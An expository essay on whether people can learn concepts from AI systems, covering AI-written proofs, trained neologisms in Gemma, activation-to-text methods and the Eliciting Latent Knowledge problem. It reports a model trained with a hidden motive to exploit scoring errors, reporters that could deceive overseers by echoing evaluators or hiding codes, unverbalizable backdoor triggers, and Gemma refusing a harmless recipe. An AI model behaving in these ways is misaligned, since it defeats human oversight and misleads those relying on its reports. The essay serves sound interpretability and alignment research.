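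She called the paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked one of OpenAI's models to put together claims scattered across it. She found a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction at the centre of the proof. A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few random checks will show whether someone wrote it correctly. She would have expected one of two other codes, and called this one "some alien craziness". She thought there might be another proof that uses a more natural code.

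This is the best candidate for a machine-only concept in the mathematicians' accounts, but it differs from Ben's iron. Ann had no definition of Ben's group that would work for a new tile, while Moshkovitz had a definition that covers every case. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Lean definitions are built from basic notions that people chose, so a complete translation exists. That night, Moshkovitz still lacked the concept's inferential role, meaning why anyone would build such a code and what else it might be good for. Kuhn wrote about people who learn concepts they can't translate, whereas Moshkovitz still had to learn the concept after she had the translation.

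Her comments are a first reaction to a badly written paper, and the code may seem less alien once somebody explains it well. She expected there to be "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

The proof of the local smoothing conjecture may also contain something new. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture specifies how much weaker the focusing is when averaged over a stretch of time. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in all dimensions. According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the proof introduces a novel auxiliary partial differential equation, which is not part of the problem but helps to solve it. To have learned the idea behind this equation, a mathematician would need to understand how it works in this proof and be able to say which other problems it might help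 with and where it would fail.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes manuscripts like this proof as "raw research data" rather than finished science, and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results.

### Are people using the ideas?

The clearest example of mathematicians working with an AI's idea comes from a different problem, finding a minimum spanning tree. Given a list of possible cable links between towns, a minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the towns with the least total length of cable. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that always finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. People had looked for such a method for decades. Aaronson quotes the three as saying that AI generated the main ideas entirely,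 and that they then verified the argument and worked to "simplify and clarify" it.

Simplifying an argument is much better evidence of understanding than repeating it, because removing a step requires knowing what it was for. It would be even stronger evidence if the three, or somebody else, used the same ideas to solve a different problem.

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a more ordinary use, asking models for references, explanations, counterexamples and proofs. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find flaws in it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't take their agreement as conclusive, since their errors are not independent.

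In an October update to his post, Aaronson predicted that if mathematicians came to understand the clever new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they would do all sorts of new things with them. Few had yet had time to do so. People took years to make full use of much shorter human proofs, so we can conclude little from a lack of applications after two months.

### Checking every step

When Fortnow started graduate school in 1985, his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He says he only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

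Lean does what Fortnow did in those first hours, but far more reliably. Aaronson points out that a Lean check certifies a proof to a much higher standard than journals normally require. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but they can do that without understanding the proof. So after the check, a mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true but no closer to answering Sipser.

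*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came as a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines. Someone reading one line a second, nonstop, would need more than six months to finish it. Like the child with her notebook of chess variations, that reader could in principle verify every line and still not see why the proof works.

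Fortnow's story is also a reason not to blame all of this on machines. He gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs, even after hearing their authors explain them. The mathematician Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof of one of the theorems. We should compare a machine's idea with human ideas that were similarly difficult and had been known for a similar time before concluding that it is beyond people.

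### What mathematicians disagree about

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It argues that AI companies harm mathematics by treating open problems as a benchmark. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that answers alone are not enough, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what to ask for.

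András Juhász is less concerned than Cohn about who makes the discoveries. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Both men value understanding, but they seem to disagree about whether large numbers of machine proofs threaten it.

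Another dispute is about who should explain a proof. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, holds that anyone who proves a theorem must at least say which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She accuses OpenAI of failing to attribute ideas properly. Fortnow replies to complaints about the writing that people's early proofs are often unclear too. That is true, but Håstad could have told a puzzled student what he had been thinking. A model can also answer questions, though its explanation may not match how it found the proof. If nobody marks the new steps, readers have to search hundreds of papers to find the concepts worth learning.

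Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", since a new proof no longer shows that anybody understands it. Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a group of theorists who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them, perhaps with a blackboard talk. An examiner could remove one of a theorem's assumptions and ask which step of the proof fails.

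## Can new words or machine-written explanations carry a concept across?

Grandmasters could see AlphaZero's moves, but AlphaZero couldn't produce a description of what those moves had in common. People can at least ask a language model for an explanation, because it learned to use words from human text. For the same reason, success in explaining a language model's concepts is weaker evidence that the concepts of a system that trained itself can be explained.

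### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues think a language model's concept of good code differs from ours, and they argue that familiar words hide such differences. For example, the "sentiment neuron" is a single activation in a network that tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

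One rival view is that the problem will disappear as models grow, because they come to share more of our concepts. In a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poetry and working code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that odd failures will probably persist, such as when one meaningless word in a prompt completely changes a model's answer. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen again once machines can do things that people can't. KataGo's trouble with rings supports the first reply. The second is less certain, since a machine may outperform us by calculating further with concepts we already have.

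Another rival view is that existing words are enough, because a long enough description can explain anything. Hewitt and colleagues agree that such a description may exist for any concept, but think it would be too clumsy to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would struggle to form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from that description. This is a good argument for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the title of their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Kuhn thought that some terms have no translation at any length, whereas Hewitt and colleagues need only claim that the translation is too long.

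A new word also doesn't teach anybody what it means, as they acknowledge. Many two-year-olds can say "seven".

### How to train a word

A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called its embedding. To teach the model a new word, researchers add one embedding and train only that, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They use the word in prompts such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, and pair each prompt with an answer that fits the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts the embedding to make the fitting answer more likely and the other less likely. When the word isn't used, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

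Hewitt and colleagues used this method to study Gemma, a Google language model. They had Gemma answer many questions several times each and score its own answers. Then they trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stood for "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely not good, Gemma refused and wrote that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores.

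A person who reads these answers learns that Gemma rates refusals low and perhaps that it rates rich language high. But the word had only a modest effect. Gemma, which rates most answers 4 out of 5, gave the "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

### A "lack" answer

Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a newer version of Gemma what its new words meant (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). For a word that stood for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. This seemed odd, so the researchers tried asking for "a lack answer" without using the new word. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu reads, in part, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The answers of Gemini, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the new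 word, shrank from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that works for machines but strikes people as unrelated. It may be less alien than that, since someone who heard the phrase "a lack answer" might well guess that the answer should leave things out. Both models also learned English from people, so they could have picked up the connection from us.

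Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions more systematically with seven concepts, training a new word for each on 2,100 examples. They collected one-word synonyms and asked Gemma twelve open questions about each word, such as what kinds of answers it describes. Gemini condensed the replies into a single instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word in a prompt with the synonym or the instruction to see whether it had the same effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

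They measured the effect as a share of the distance between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, its "lack" answers 15.8, and the single-sentence training examples 1.2, so asking for a "lack" answer took Gemma (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65 per cent of the way.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Most common synonym |
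|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The longer descriptions did well on average, even though nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But a description can score well and still mislead a reader. The one for "wrong answers" recommends random words or strings of characters, misspellings and refusals. A person who read it would learn the concept of gibberish. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, so the description scored even higher than the training examples in plug-in evaluation. But the concept of gibberish leaves out other wrong answers, such as a confidently stated wrong date for a battle. The description therefore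 distorts the concept in the same way as Ann's "heavy tiles".

Training has to start from some embedding, and many of the synonyms come from that starting point. The researchers started the "short answers" word from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". They started the "like" word from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". So the synonyms may partly reflect the starting embedding rather than what the word came to mean. Some of these synonyms still had an effect. Asking for a "precise" answer moved Gemma's answers 48 per cent of the way to short ones.

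People defined all seven concepts, so the experiment shows that a concept can go from people into a model and partly come back out as words. Another of the new words came closer to a machine's concept. It stood for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, which is hard for a person to judge by reading. Only the model learned to use this word. When the prompt included it, 67 per cent of answers met the standard, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead.

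### Turning activations into text

Trained words start from examples that somebody has chosen. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that starts from the activations and needs no list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of a language model:

1. The first copy stays frozen and reads some text. The researchers record its activations at one layer, at one point in the text.
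2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives these activations and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations.

Training rewards the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations accurately, and meanwhile improves the reconstructor. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

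FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average list over many texts. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The researchers couldn't start from untrained copies because the verbalizer had never received activations as input, so it wrote nonsense. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read many texts and guess which features a language model would use to predict the next words. Training both copies on these guesses brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

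The method has already helped researchers find a problem in a model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began. In one case it did so before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This made them suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

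The researchers also edited the verbalizer's text. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the text with a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house". So the text captured something the model was using, although imperfectly.

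In another test, researchers trained a model to misbehave, and an automated auditor had to discover its hidden motive, which was to exploit known errors in the scoring system used in training. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the method and in less than 3 per cent with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). People had invented the motive and described it in documents on which the model trained, so it could certainly be put into words.

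### Does a good reconstruction mean that a reader has understood?

Some early runs that skipped the first round of training produced garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. The text had become a code that only the two copies could use. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that a person could learn anything from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their final versions also relied on a hidden code. When they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French, the score dropped only slightly. So the reconstructor mostly used the ordinary meaning of the words, which a person could read too.

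The ordinary meaning is often false, however. In one case, the verbalizer read activations from a text about Korean historical records and named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such errors were common, and they didn't become rarer as the reconstruction improved. They were usually close to the truth, which may be why they did little harm to the score. If the text is about the Joseon dynasty, an explanation that names the wrong Joseon king still lets the reconstructor produce roughly the right activations. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable for a reader to use it to decide which statements to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes, and trusting a detail more if it keeps coming up at neighbouring points in the text.

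Someone trying to learn the model's concepts needs statements about what the model was doing with the text. Readers can't check these against the text itself, as they can with statements about the text.

Another problem is that an explanation may work for one reader and not for another. Suppose Ben writes a note about one of his tiles, and his twin brother, who grew up with the same magnet, picks out the right tile from the note. This shows that the note is good enough for the twin, but Ann might read it and think of heavy tiles. The reconstructor is like Ben's twin, since it began as part of a copy of the model it reads about. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show what Ann had understood, much as Quine's linguist could pass every test with more than one translation.

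Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether other readers could recover known facts from the text, such as a user's occupation, and the results improved with training. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent on one task. But the graders and the auditor were all language models, trained on much the same human writing as the model the text described.

The researchers also worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model secretly trained to react to a trigger may be unable to describe the trigger. The first round of training adds to this worry, because it taught the verbalizer to write the kind of thing Claude predicted a language model would detect. If Claude wouldn't have predicted a concept, the verbalizer may instead describe the nearest one that Claude would have.

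### What a model is ready to say

Variance is a poor guide to importance, as another Anthropic study from 2026 suggests. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. They asked how a tiny change in the activations at some layer would alter what the model says, now or later in the text. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian, which gives their method its name, the Jacobian lens. They averaged it over a thousand texts:

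- J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t
- Word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here h(t) is the list of activations at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the list in the last layer at the same or a later position. "Norm" rescales the result, and W is the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output.

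In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider" partway through, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the model's activations that a few dozen such word patterns can account for. It makes up at most 10 per cent of the variance. To see how much it matters, they split the model's activations for various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the part outside. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to swap its choice for another before it answered. The new choice was among the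 model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the part inside the J-space, but in only 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside.

So a text that explained 80 per cent of the variance could in principle leave out everything the model was about to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using variance to measure how much of a network people understand, for their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and the same point counts against that measure.

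Much of a model's processing happens outside the J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It was evidently also using information about the language in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

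People similarly use their own grammar all day but can rarely explain it. That part of a model is also a natural place to look for machine-only concepts, but the lens is badly suited to finding them because it can only name concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Pierucci and colleagues find the same fault in searches that start from human labels. For example, "prompt injection", a common term for hidden instructions that hijack a model, shows up in the lens as two separate words. Sometimes the highest-scoring words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful that the researchers have failed to recognise.

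These methods would be hard to apply to AlphaZero. Its network outputs moves instead of words, so the same calculation would produce a list of moves. A copy of AlphaZero couldn't serve as a verbalizer either, because it has never learned language. Researchers would have to train a language model to describe AlphaZero's activations, and that model would start with only human chess vocabulary.

### Explanations that made people worse

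All of these methods can score well without teaching a person anything. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a standard that requires teaching. He called machine learning "ultra-strong" if people get measurably better at a task after reading what the machine has learned.

Readable rules aren't always enough to carry a concept across. Programs once learned decision trees, which are branching series of simple questions about the board, for judging certain chess endgames. Researchers had chosen the features used in the questions, but chess experts still found the trees hard to understand because of their complexity.

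Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in which people classified new cases better after reading rules that a machine had learned from examples. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then asked whether such rules could also do harm, in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands, in which players take turns occupying cells and win by holding three cells on the same island or three with the same resource. Participants saw a position with two moves highlighted and had to choose the better one. Some learned from examples with written and visual explanations generated from a program's rules, while others learned without the machine's help. The researchers measured the effect of an explanation by the difference it made to people's accuracy on new positions.

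The explanations helped significantly in some cases and made people significantly worse in others. Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". To be useful, a rule has to be short enough to learn, and applying it mustn't require people to keep too much in mind at once. Two rules for winning noughts and crosses in two moves show the difference:

- Make a move after which your opponent can't win immediately and has no reply that stops you from winning immediately.
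- Make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. (A pair is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty.)

The first rule, which an earlier program learned, is short, but a player has to imagine every reply to use it. If five of the nine squares are full after the move, there are four replies to check. The second rule only requires counting what is on the board. The program could learn it because Ai and colleagues had given it the concept of a pair.

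This is better evidence about teaching than the chess experiment, which had no comparison group. With some of these explanations, people did worse at a game that children play than they did on their own, so even a correct explanation can do harm.

But the experiment involved a concept already familiar to people. The researchers supplied the notion of a pair, and experienced players already know how to make two threats at once. Better performance also doesn't prove that someone has the machine's concept, since Ann would do much better with "the heavy tiles" than with no idea at all.

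### Predicting the machine's judgment

The prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose would have suited the grandmasters, and it works for language models too. Suppose someone wants to learn which answers a model rates highly, and the model's explanation is that it favors flowery language. She then has to predict how it will rate answers she hasn't seen.

Adding flowery answers that the model scores badly would show whether she had learned more than a slogan. It would also help to test a second group who had seen only examples of the model's scores, without the conversation. Michie's standard requires the explanation to improve on what people manage without it, and a clever person can learn a lot from examples alone.

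If nobody can look up the machine's judgment, Kim and colleagues would measure something that depends on it, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. That is a weaker test of the concept, because ratings can rise for many reasons.

Kim and colleagues favour conversation because a fixed explanation can't be adjusted to what each reader knows. The rule about pairs is unnecessary for someone who already looks for double threats and not enough for someone who has never played. A tutor like the one they imagine for chess could stay inside a learner's cognitive window and notice when she has misunderstood. They admit that the method is hard to evaluate, since no two conversations are the same and the learner's questions become part of the explanation, and that it may be the wrong tool for a model that is trying to deceive.

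To save time and money, they suggest developing such tutors with language models as the learners, and testing on people later. The tests on people matter a great deal, because a language model that had read the same text as its tutor might know at once what to do with "a lack answer", and its score would then be little evidence of how a person would manage.

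## Why can a translator not simply be trained on human answers?

Someone who only wants to know whether her diamond is safe doesn't need to learn a machine's concepts. A translator would be enough if it could read what the machine has worked out and answer her questions in ordinary words. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), explains why the obvious way to build one, training it on questions that people can already answer, might fail.

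### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond with a camera and many sensors and mechanical devices. An AI system operates the devices. Its main part is a predictor, which takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

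Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor has to keep track of the trick somehow. Its activations therefore contain a fact that the owner would want to know and that the video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the system to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

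The simplest approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on easy cases, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly when the tampering isn't obvious.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator computes the diamond's location from the activations and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. If people are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistakes.

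### Two diagrams of the same room

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the owner and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. For a very small vault, the two diagrams might look like this:

- The owner's diagram: plan → diamond in the room → picture
- The predictor's diagram: plan → p and q → picture

The variables p and q describe the vault in terms of physics that nobody has discovered, and the owner has no word for either. Each is 0 or 1. The diamond is in the room exactly when p and q are equal, and the camera shows an empty pedestal only when p is 1 and q is 0.

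| p | q | Diamond in the room? | Picture | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, a thief has used an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. The direct translator checks whether p equals q and answers no, while the human simulator uses the picture and answers yes.

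Any reporter that answers from p and q has to get the first three rows right, so its answer can vary only in the fourth. Exactly two rules therefore fit the training data: the direct translator and the human simulator. No number of extra videos of the first three situations would distinguish them. The human simulator is the same kind of distortion as Ann's "heavy tiles", except that here a machine has failed to learn a human's concept.

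Christiano and colleagues speak of an "ontology mismatch" when the predictor describes the world in different terms from ours. It can be fairly harmless. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, a translator can find the diamond by checking the points one by one. Or the predictor might work at a higher level than people do, and forecast events from principles about how ideas spread without representing anybody's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not have short explanations at all. They use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK that consists in finding the correspondence between two such diagrams, and in 2021 they couldn't say whether it was 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent. (One could also teach the owner about p and q, which is a different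 project.)

### Staged thefts and simple reporters

The owner could try to get the fourth row into the training data by staging thefts. A colleague tampers with the camera, fools everyone who watches the video, and then labels the video correctly. A reporter that copies ordinary viewers will lose points. But the colleague can only use tricks that people can think of. Another bad reporter could copy an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a person might invent. It would get all the staged thefts right and still miss the theft that depends on undiscovered physics.

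If the data can't separate the two reporters, penalising complexity during training might. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about what they see, while a direct translator only needs definitions like "p equals q", so the penalty should favour the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues answer that the size of the human simulator depends only on people, whereas the size of the direct translator depends on the predictor. Suppose it takes a million lines of code to simulate a viewer. If the predictor tracks solid objects, a hundred lines might be enough to define "diamond". If it tracks quantum fields, the definition might take two million lines, and the penalty would then favour the simulator. The remedy would fail for the most sophisticated predictors, which people would most need to question.

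Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while a human simulator has to infer a belief from the video every time. That might still be quick if the training questions are easy, but they couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make it slow enough for the penalty to favour the direct translator.

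### A reporter that answers at random

After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several people suggested using pairs of situations that look identical on camera, such as the first and last rows of the table. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, but a direct translator won't. So one could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's activations change but the video doesn't.

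A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the activations as a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a program generates random choices. It then describes one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Suppose a thousand videos show a diamond and 50 of them are fake. A viewer who knows these odds but can't tell which videos are fake gives each one a 5 per cent chance of being fake. The reporter will call about 50 videos fake, so its answers vary as much as a direct translator's. But it picks those videos at random, so on average only two or three of them will actually be fake.

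Random answers should be useless to anyone else, so other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. The reporter could get around this too, by encoding the activations in answers that nobody can check. For example, each description it gives of the far side of the moon could stand for a different pattern of activations. The Alignment Research Center admits that this counterexample needs an extra pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter could hide such a code, and it gave prizes to proposals that no simpler counterexample could defeat.

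These counterexamples all describe what could happen, and most come with no estimate of how likely it is. This is deliberate, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor turns out, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible way it could fail. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50 per cent. Someone who only needs a method that usually works can take the counterexamples less seriously, but needs evidence about what training usually produces.

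### Can a finite list of answers settle what "diamond" means?

A post called *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers what would follow if somebody solved the problem. A solution should be safe, meaning that the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, and useful, meaning that it correctly answers yes in at least one case that people could not label. If both hold, one can add the new case to the training data and repeat the process. If one can always find a predictor that has computed something relevant to the remaining cases, the process can only stop when the reporter answers every case correctly.

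That would include cases strange enough to make people revise their concepts. How they revise them depends on what they care about, but the training questions covered only plain facts, such as the position of a diamond, so it is unclear how the reporter would have learned what people care about.

The discussion under the post gives the example of a hypothetical surgical robot that turns a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have labelled thousands of healthy dogs and safe diamonds without indicating that this change harms a dog but not a diamond.

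The post doesn't claim to prove anything impossible, and it doesn't show that the repeated training would ever reach its end point. It also seems to shift halfway from clear cases to unclear ones. Christiano and colleagues only want answers to straightforward questions in clear cases, and a missing diamond is a clear case, even if the theft was ingenious. A reporter could answer "unclear" about the mirrored dog, and the system could then choose another plan. The post argues that knowing when to answer "unclear" also requires knowing what people value. That may be true of the dog, but a cautious reporter could answer "unclear" far more often than necessary and still help guard diamonds.

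A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* makes a simpler argument that doesn't involve repeated training. People could give the same answers to all the easy questions in two different settings, even though the right answer to some new question differs between them. A reporter that has seen only the easy answers can't distinguish the two settings, so if it must never wrongly say yes, it has to answer no to the new question. This is hard to dispute, but it applies to every kind of learning, including a child's discovery of what "seven" means. The argument rules out certainty but leaves open whether a trained reporter would generalise as we do.

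### True in some dictionary

Even if training could guarantee a reporter that always reads the predictor's variables and never simulates a person, an argument from logic suggests that this wouldn't be enough.

An interpretation gives each word a meaning, and logicians call a sentence true in an interpretation if it is true under those meanings. For example, "Snow is green" is true in an interpretation where "green" means white. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that any consistent set of sentences in the standard logical language is true in some interpretation. Training a reporter amounts to looking for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the teacher's answers true, and there may be many such interpretations.

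In the vault example, two dictionaries make all the owner's training answers true. Under the first, "the diamond is in the room" means "p equals q", and under the second it means "p is 0 or q is 1". A reporter with the second dictionary translates the predictor's variables without error by its own rules, but in the fourth row it tells the owner that her diamond is safe when it is not. If she adds that row to the training data with her own mistaken answer, only the second dictionary will make all her answers true.

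Quine's "rabbit" and "rabbit part" were also rival readings of the same answers, but no test could separate them. The vault's owner, by contrast, could walk in and find out that her reporter has learned the wrong translation.

The argument is weaker when the reporter has to answer many different questions. A dictionary that confuses diamonds with eggs might give correct answers about where things are, but it will give a wrong answer when someone asks what happens if you drop one. Each further question eliminates some of the odd dictionaries, or at least makes them longer. If many kinds of minds converge on the same concepts, as Wentworth expects, the intended dictionary should also be one of the shortest. But more questions of the same kind don't eliminate a dictionary that matches whatever the teacher believes, because the training data record the teacher's beliefs.

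One possible solution is to get labels from experts who study how the predictor computes its output. They would answer questions about p and q by tracing what these variables do inside the network, and perhaps by finding when they first appeared in training. Training a reporter on these answers would at least encourage it to use the predictor's structure, but it would also learn the experts' mistakes.

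### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the original worry into a theorem. They distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside has given an honest answer, though not a true one. In their definition, an answer y to a question about Y is honest if it is the agent's best guess:

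- P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every possible answer ŷ

Here P stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. During training, an evaluator rewards the agent whenever the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes, so the human simulator is one example.

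Their main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator is right about every situation in training. An agent that aims at the truth and one that aims at the evaluator's opinion therefore do equally well.
2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and there the two agents give different answers.
3. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform as well as possible in training.
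4. Then it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The conclusion is more modest than the title. Honesty isn't guaranteed, but it could still be possible, or even likely. The argument depends mostly on step 3, but real training methods favour some networks over others with the same score, if only because some are easier to reach by small adjustments of the weights. Penalties on complexity or computing time are attempts to use this. Still, the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, however good the feedback.

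A companion theorem has a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs as well as possible is the evaluation simulator. Human evaluators do make predictable mistakes. But a real network may not perform as well as possible, and might ignore a rare mistake that is hard to learn.

Friedl and colleagues also make assumptions that favour the reporter. The agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. Every question is unambiguously about the value of one variable. Most importantly, the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and the developers agree with it about what those variables are. In the vault, this would mean that the predictor already had a variable for "diamond in the room". The difficulty in the theorem therefore arises even without ontology mismatch, when both sides share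 all their concepts. Without that assumption, as Friedl and colleagues point out, it isn't clear what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world.

### Evidence that training finds the truth

One reason to expect training to produce an honest translator is that a capable model has already computed what is true. A translator that reads off the result should be simpler than one that reconstructs a mistaken human's reasoning. Experiments with language models give this some support.

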